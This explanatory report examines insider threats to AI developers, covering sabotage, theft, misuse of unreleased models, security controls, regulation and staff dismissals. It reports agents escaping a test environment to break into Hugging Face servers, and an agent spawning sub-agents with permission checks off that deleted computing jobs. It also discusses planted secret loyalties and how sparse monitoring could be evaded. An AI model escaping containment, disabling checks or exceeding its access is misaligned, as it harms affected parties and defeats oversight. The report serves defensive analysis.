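To show the possible scale, they imagine foreign spies corrupting a leading coding model in late 2028. In their scenario, AI by then writes about 95% of new code at top American technology companies. The developer discovers the problem after nine months, and nobody can tell which software is safe. Anthropic is already close to that share of AI-written code. It reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's own code contributions in September.

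Developers also use their models to help build the next ones. Delaney and colleagues warn that a corrupted model could therefore pass its fault to its successor, even after the insider has left.

### Misusing an unreleased model

Companies use new models internally before they release them. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, and OpenAI used GPT-4 for about six months before its launch. Some staff also work with versions that have no safeguards, because testers need to know what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

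An insider with access to a model without safeguards could use it for a cyberattack or to develop a weapon. The AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra without safeguards may therefore be a better guide to what this insider could do than to what an ordinary customer could do.

The extra danger is the gap between what the internal model can do and what public models can do. The gap shrinks when the company releases the model or a competitor catches up. Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since competitors would benefit too. The gap would then last longer.

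### One sabotage case and several thefts

The best-known sabotage case comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024 it confirmed that it had fired an intern for allegedly having "maliciously interfered" with the training of its models, according to Fortune (2024). It confirmed this about two months after the dismissal, following posts on Chinese social media.

ByteDance then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company claimed he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. ByteDance also said the damage was limited to one research project. No news outlet appears to have reported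 a ruling, so these are only the employer's claims.

If ByteDance is right, the case resembles the American ones from the 1990s, in which a technical worker with legitimate access had a grievance about work. The case had nothing to do with AI taking his job. Soon after the lawsuit became public, a paper he had co-wrote won a prize at a leading AI conference, according to *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance...* (Xu, 2024).

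The other prominent cases involve taking information. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and began stealing its secrets three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages about the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

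In August the judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge upheld the theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding was sentenced to a day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

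The newest case is at OpenAI, where staff found an audio recorder on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had installed it about two days earlier, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined in 2025 and had no right to attend meetings there. OpenAI fired him. According to Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026), the company said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

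Prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit the Saudi former OpenAI engineer for an AI project. They have left open whether the engineer wanted to help a foreign government, improve his own business prospects, or both (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). A judge later granted him $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for Saudi Arabia (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). He is charged with intercepting conversations and has not stood trial.

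Reese and colleagues also cite older accusations that engineers took source code from Tesla and Yahoo. Most publicly known cases are thefts, but sabotage may be more common than the record suggests because it can pass for a bug. Theft is easier to trace, since a thief usually has a new employer or business that can lead investigators to them. None of the reports suggests that AI had taken the accused person's job.

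### Researchers who automate their own work

Anthropic estimates, based on ratings by its models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Few workers in other industries see AI take over their tasks so quickly, and few have such dangerous access.

Nobody appears to have published a survey of AI developers' staff, or systematic interviews with them, about being replaced. Their motives therefore have to be inferred from those of other workers, whose circumstances are very different.

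Several things weaken senior researchers' motive for sabotage. They are well paid, so they are less likely to face the shortage of money that seems to explain much of the crime in Brazil. Many also own shares in their employer, which sabotage would put at risk. They chose to build systems that automate work, and some are proud of succeeding.

Money may not prevent wounded pride, however. A researcher who spent years becoming an expert could resent a manager who now prefers the model's ideas. Changing jobs may not help, because rival developers are automating the same work.

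The ByteDance case suggests another grievance. Researchers need computing power for their experiments, and so do AI agents that run their own. If a developer gives more computing power to the agents, many more people could have a complaint about resources, and most would still have access to the training systems.

### Contractors, objectors and recruits

Developers also rely on contractors who label data or rate a model's answers. In September 2025 WIRED reported that more than 200 people doing this work on Google's AI had lost their jobs, and that some feared they had been training their replacements. These contractors earn far less than researchers, so losing their jobs may hurt them more.

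Raters have narrow access, but it includes the data that shapes a model's behaviour. An angry rater could give bad answers high marks. A single rater probably couldn't do much, especially if the developer collects several opinions on each answer and discards outliers. A group could do more, and the developer might mistake the sabotage for carelessness.

Some staff object to what their employer is building, and their aims could lead to opposite acts. A person who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe has a reason to delay research and a strong reason not to publish the model's weights. Someone who thinks no company should control such a powerful technology might publish them. So far, objectors have mostly acted in the open. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter asking for the right to warn people about risks. Others have resigned.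 An objector who did turn to sabotage might be hard to spot, because he would not need a bad review or a dismissal to prompt him.

States can recruit an employee by offering money or a job in the employee's home country, appealing to patriotism, or threatening relatives. They can also supply technical help that a lone employee lacks. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers of a model's integrity and insiders as moderately likely, and note that the two groups overlap when a state recruits an employee.

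The court cases give that view only modest support. Prosecutors presented Ding and Alfozan as national security concerns, but one judge found too little evidence that Ding intended to help China, and another found too little evidence that Alfozan spied for Saudi Arabia. Competent spies may not get caught. It is equally possible that suspicion falls too readily on foreign staff, which could give them a grievance.

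### Executives who can override the controls

A chief executive who wants to corrupt a model can change the company rules that an engineer would have to get past. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls, give business reasons for unusual access and influence internal reviews. They worry most about a sudden jump in AI capabilities, when an executive might be tempted to make a very powerful model loyal to himself.

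The motive would be ambition, so most of the research on grievances explains little about it. The act is also hard to classify as sabotage, because the executive would have deliberately corrupted the company's product but the company might profit from it. The law is also unclear. Banerjee and Aarne believe that no court has tested whether the main US computer-crime law covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

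No public evidence suggests that an executive has planted a secret loyalty. The closest precedent is Volkswagen, which sold diesel vehicles with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. The software had a hidden, triggered behaviour that served the company that built it. This lasted for years although people inside the company knew about it, and outside researchers exposed it by testing cars on the road.

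### Fewer insiders, but fewer witnesses

If AI takes over more of the work, a developer may need fewer people with access to its most sensitive systems. That would reduce the number of potential saboteurs and leave each one fewer colleagues to trick or recruit. The logic bomb in DTEX's case, for example, depended on a password from a junior colleague.

Colleagues are also a safeguard, because they can notice something wrong, as they did in many of the 2005 cases. A simple calculation shows how the two effects compare:

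**successful attacks per year = people with access × chance that each attempts one × chance that every reviewer misses it**

Suppose that 1,000 people can change a developer's training systems, and that each year one in 10,000 such people tries to sabotage them. Three colleagues check each change, and each independently has a 50% chance of noticing an attack, so all three would miss one attack in eight. The table shows what happens as AI replaces some of these people.

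| People with access | Who checks each change | One successful attack every |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Three colleagues | 80 years |
| 250 | One colleague | 80 years |
| 250 | One colleague, with attempts twice as common | 40 years |
| 250 | Nobody | 40 years |
| 250 | One colleague and an AI reviewer as good as a colleague | 160 years |

Losing two of the three reviewers cancels the benefit of removing three quarters of the staff. The real effect of losing those reviewers could be smaller, because colleagues tend to miss the same things, so the second and third reviewers add less than the calculation assumes.

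The remaining reviewers may also check code less well. According to Anthropic's filing, its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Nobody can read 45 times as much code with the same care, so AI has to do much of the checking.

An AI reviewer could make up for the missing colleagues. It doesn't get tired, and it isn't friends with the saboteur. OpenAI said it had used its own models to work out where the hidden recorder came from and which employee had planted it. But if one model both writes and checks the code, a flaw in that model could affect both the code and the review. The last row also assumes that the insider can't change the reviewer's instructions.

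Colleagues can also refuse to take part. Suppose an executive needs three engineers to make a model secretly loyal to him, and one engineer in ten would agree. The chance that all three agree is one in a thousand, and any who refuse could warn others. If AI agents can do the work, he may need one engineer or none. A well-trained model might also refuse, but he may have access to a version without safeguards.

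Employees don't reliably refuse or speak up, as the Volkswagen case shows, so this protection was never complete. Losing it would still matter most when the saboteur is an executive. With good AI review, a smaller team could be safer from sabotage by an engineer than the larger team was, because fewer people could become saboteurs. But an executive who controls the reviewers gains power each time AI replaces a colleague whose cooperation he would have needed.

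## How do AI developers protect themselves from their own staff?

AI developers mostly describe their security in terms from a single report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They wanted to give developers and governments a common language for discussing how to protect models from theft. They identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights and estimated which attackers could manage each, according to a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, from Irregular, the company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They also defined five security levels, and a developer reaches a level when it can probably stop the attackers listed for it.

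| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

SL3 is the lowest security level meant to stop insiders. But an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service also has that service's help, so stopping that employee takes SL4 or SL5. At SL5, the attackers may have expertise years ahead of anything public, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. A developer that says it is secure against insiders could therefore mean anything from SL3 to SL5.

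### Which insiders each developer claims to withstand

Anthropic has published the most detail. It protects its more capable models under a standard called AI Safety Level 3. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the standard is meant to stop "unsophisticated insiders" and attackers who don't work for a state. It does not cover states or sophisticated insiders, because stopping them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

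Anthropic doesn't claim to withstand "sophisticated" insiders, a category it defines by access rather than skill. It includes anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. These are the staff who most resemble the saboteurs in the 2005 study, about 90% of whom had received privileged access when they joined.

Until May 2025, this exclusion covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, according to the public history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). The company kept the wider exclusion in its August 2026 risk report and added that no leading developer meets the higher standard, according to a security researcher's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

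Anthropic does recommend more for the industry as a whole. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the policy urges developers to guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4. That would cover an executive who wants a model loyal to himself, but it is only a recommendation.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, requires safeguards that are "robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misaligned models. This is broader than Anthropic's wording because it excludes no one. But it is a goal, and it doesn't show how capable an insider OpenAI could stop today.

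Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability, so the protection it recommends against insiders depends on which level a model needs. xAI's August 2025 framework aims to stop a motivated thief who doesn't work for a state. Read literally, that would include an employee acting alone but not one working for a government.

The system cards that developers publish with new models are less helpful here because they mostly cover how the model behaves. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how, before staff could use the model, it went through a 24-hour review that included checks on whether it was hiding its abilities.

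### Fewer people with access

In 2024, RAND advised AI developers to immediately reduce the number of people authorised to access model weights. Under Anthropic's plans from that October, researchers use tools that run the model for them, so they never handle the weights file. Anyone who does need the weights gets temporary access with the fewest permissions possible.

Other developers may have weaker protections. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that some model weights were still stored on researchers' own computers.

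This measure mainly prevents theft, and it works better alongside a limit on how fast data can leave the network. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, copying them at 10 megabytes a second takes more than two days, which gives security staff time to notice. At one megabyte a second it takes over three weeks. Anthropic uses such limits but doesn't publish them.

Access restrictions make researchers wait and can make some experiments awkward, such as studying a model's internal workings. Restricting the use of unreleased models is also harder, because staff need them for their daily work. Delaney and colleagues therefore want developers to keep separate counts of the people who can use a model, retrain it, copy its weights, or use versions with fewer safety filters. The counts would also cover access to the weights of retired models that are still powerful.

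### A second person's approval

At Anthropic, a second employee has to approve each request for access to weights and other sensitive resources, so a lone thief would have to deceive or recruit a colleague. If the rule also covers changes to code and training data, it makes it harder to plant hidden behaviours in a model.

Approvals take little time. If 200 people each made one request a week and each request took five minutes to check, the whole company would spend about 17 hours a week on checks. Keeping reviewers attentive is harder. Anthropic's staff often have to approve commands proposed by its coding agent, and the company found that they pay little attention, probably because almost none of the commands are malicious. Nearly all requests for weights are presumably honest too, so a colleague may approve a dishonest one out of habit.

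Two-person approval also does little against an executive who can pressure both people. Outsiders can't judge how well the system works. Anthropic lists two-person approval among ten controls on its model weights, but in the August report it blacked out caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

### Records of changes to code and data

A developer can record every change to the code and data that shape a model, including who made it and when. If a fault appears, investigators can trace it to a specific change, and the company can undo that change. These records are the main protection against disrupted training and hidden behaviours, which may go unnoticed for months.

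Anthropic uses a Claude model to compare the stated purpose of each change to its main codebase with what the change does. The company also runs automatic tests, for example to confirm that two machines that shouldn't communicate still can't. These checks mostly cover infrastructure, because researchers add experimental code to the main codebase less consistently. A saboteur who wanted a promising experiment to fail would have more opportunity in the research code.

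Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a goal of keeping records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for insider threats. This would require storage and computing power, and researchers would have to accept AI examining most of what they do.

An incident at Anthropic shows why complete records of staff AI use matter. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic noticed only because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent made a mistake but can't confirm this without a record. The evidence would have been the same if the employee had told the agent to delete them.

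Recorded activity also isn't always reviewed. Anthropic's monitor for misbehaving AI examined only 0.2% of exchanges in one broad category of internal AI use. If it picked exchanges at random, an insider could make about 350 suspicious requests before the chance that it had examined at least one reached 50%. Anthropic has separate systems for catching human insiders.

### Vetting

Vetting means checking people before giving them access. An ordinary background check looks for convictions and false qualifications. A government security clearance can also cover finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and may involve interviews with people who know the applicant.

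Several researchers want something between the two for AI developers. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for companies that sell AI security services, call for vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. They also want governments to share classified information about threats with developers. The experts they consulted did not rank vetting among the ten most important priorities. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes personnel security among five needs of a proposed national programme to reach the highest RAND security level.

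Vetting is aimed mostly at recruits who already work for a foreign state, so it addresses theft more than revenge, since grievances usually develop after someone joins. Delaney and colleagues warn that foreign agents are hard to catch even with excellent checks. Vetting can also fail for mundane reasons. Opexus's checks, for example, didn't go back far enough to find the Akhter twins' guilty pleas.

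### Insider-risk teams

An insider-risk programme usually has a team of security, personnel and legal staff who collect warnings and decide which to investigate. RAND recommended such programmes in 2024, and Anthropic planned one that would train staff and encourage them to report risks.

Anthropic's plans also included fake model weights as bait. Almost nobody has an innocent reason to open them, so they raise far fewer false alarms than behavioural warning signs, which flag hundreds of innocent people for each saboteur. Bait works only against people who go looking for weights, so it would not catch a researcher who corrupts data he is supposed to be editing.

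The plans also included regular sweeps for hidden recording devices, like the one staff found at OpenAI. The main drawback of these teams may be lost trust, since staff who think a team exists to catch them will be slower to report their own mistakes to it.

### Departing staff and contractors

None of Anthropic's ten controls specifically covers departing staff, but some would help. Privileged logins to its cloud systems expire every hour, so a forgotten connection doesn't stay open long. Still, Muneeb Akhter needed only about an hour to delete 96 databases, so closing a leaver's connections immediately is safer.

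A company can't take back what former employees remember. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to methods for improving models and identifies 44 ways to steal them. A person can pass on some of these methods in a brief conversation. California generally doesn't let employers stop staff from joining a competitor, so developers there rely on confidentiality agreements, which also have problems.

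Contractors are a more immediate problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. They had access to one of these models, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and they took no model weights.

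Anthropic also disclosed that, from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting for its human-feedback contractors had switched off the filters that block dangerous biology requests. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the labelling companies, used the models during that time. The setting also switched off the record of what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it still had and found no sign of worrying misuse.

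A developer could vet these workers itself. If each check cost $100, checking 50,000 people would cost $5 million, which a leading developer could afford, though high turnover would increase the total. Giving each contractor a separate account that expires when the assignment ends would also help and would probably cost less.

### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most explicit, as companies that sign it agree to "protect against insider threats", including models that sabotage their developer's work or copy themselves outside the company. The code lists background checks for people who could gain access to model weights, training in how to recognise and report insider threats, and checks for tampering with training data. Signatories must also describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't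 sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU AI Act.

California's SB 53 requires leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally, and how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only one day if it could soon kill or badly hurt someone. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text.

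The American laws set no minimum standard. They require a company to describe its practices and follow them, so a developer with weak controls on insiders could comply by describing those controls honestly.

Delaney and colleagues propose that developers send regulators a separate, confidential report on insider threats. It would include the number of people with each type of access, known violations of security rules, the vetting process, and, where privacy law allows, the number of people flagged as a concern. They argue that publishing these details would help a malicious insider, and liken them to security test results, which companies rarely make public.

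Under this proposal, neither the public nor the developer's own staff could check the claims, so the regulator alone would have to do it. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reporting is only as useful as the regulator's ability to judge what it receives.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Controls on information can also silence people who want to warn of a danger, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is to separate the two. In July 2026 the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate. Around the end of September, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

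OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

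Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by humans. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. They also deny leaking information to the press about a new model design that would be harder to monitor.

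In Wang's case, OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. She says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

Both sides could be partly right. Someone can break a rule about information with good intentions, especially if the company is still writing the rules, as the researchers say OpenAI was during the investigation. Outsiders can't judge because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, which may be confidential. A reviewer trusted by both sides could read it privately, but neither side has announced such a review.

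Nobody has accused the three of sabotage, but the way OpenAI treated them could weaken its defences against sabotage. If Wang's account is accurate, OpenAI lost someone who had reported both her own mistake and a fault in the company's access controls. Other staff, who are often the first to notice that something is wrong, may decide that reporting it is risky. Korbak and co-authors write that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and ask OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI has said it is not abandoning its safety commitments.

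### Whistleblowers and foreign researchers

In a 2024 public letter, some OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff objected to broad confidentiality agreements that they said stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. SB 53 now protects some staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a major danger to officials or their managers. It may not protect someone who shares information with an outside evaluator such as METR.

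Anthropic has a policy against retaliation that lets staff report violations of its scaling policy. In 2026 the company added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The anti-retaliation policy covers departures from Anthropic's own rules, so an employee who thinks the rules themselves are too weak may have less protection.

Employees who warn about weak security may also need protection. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company gave him an official warning for sending its board a memo about the risk of Chinese espionage. By his account, human resources called the worry racist and unconstructive. OpenAI later fired him, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8*.

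Companies have reason to be careful about suspecting staff because of their nationality. American security clearances normally require citizenship, so a developer that demanded a clearance for sensitive work would exclude most foreign researchers. Suppose 1,000 people have access to such work and 400 of them are foreign citizens. Three of the 1,000 secretly work for a state, and two of those three are foreign citizens. Excluding the foreign citizens would remove two spies and 398 innocent people, and leave one spy. It could also give many of the 398 a grievance, and some would take their knowledge to competitors, perhaps abroad.

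Restricting access reduces this conflict. If only 40 of 1,000 staff can handle the weights, a developer can vet those 40 thoroughly, whatever their nationality, and leave the other 960 alone. Some risk would remain, because the 960 would still be exposed to valuable methods through their work.

Developers also need to distinguish open disagreement from a threat. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. A security team that treated a signature as a warning sign would suspect 394 people who had disagreed publicly under their own names.

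### No public plan for replaced researchers

No AI developer appears to have published a plan for handling grievances among its own staff as AI takes over their work. Anthropic's reports treat automated research as a risk, mainly because AI could then improve very quickly, but none of its ten controls on weights addresses how its researchers might feel about being replaced. Delaney and colleagues name personal grievances as a possible motive for insiders. They ask developers to report evidence of motive about individuals, such as background checks and broken security rules, but not planned job cuts.

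Developers may have private plans, since there are good reasons to keep the details of insider security secret. Some existing controls, such as requiring a second person's approval, would work as well against a researcher who resents being replaced as against a spy. But the researchers most affected often have legitimate access to training code and data, and a developer that doesn't know they are angry has less reason to check their changes carefully.

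A developer could begin by counting the people with sensitive access whose work it expects to automate or cut in the next year. Its personnel department could compile the number from existing plans, and the security team could then review those people's access. The number would belong in the confidential report to regulators, because if it were published, researchers could learn that their jobs were at risk before their managers told them.
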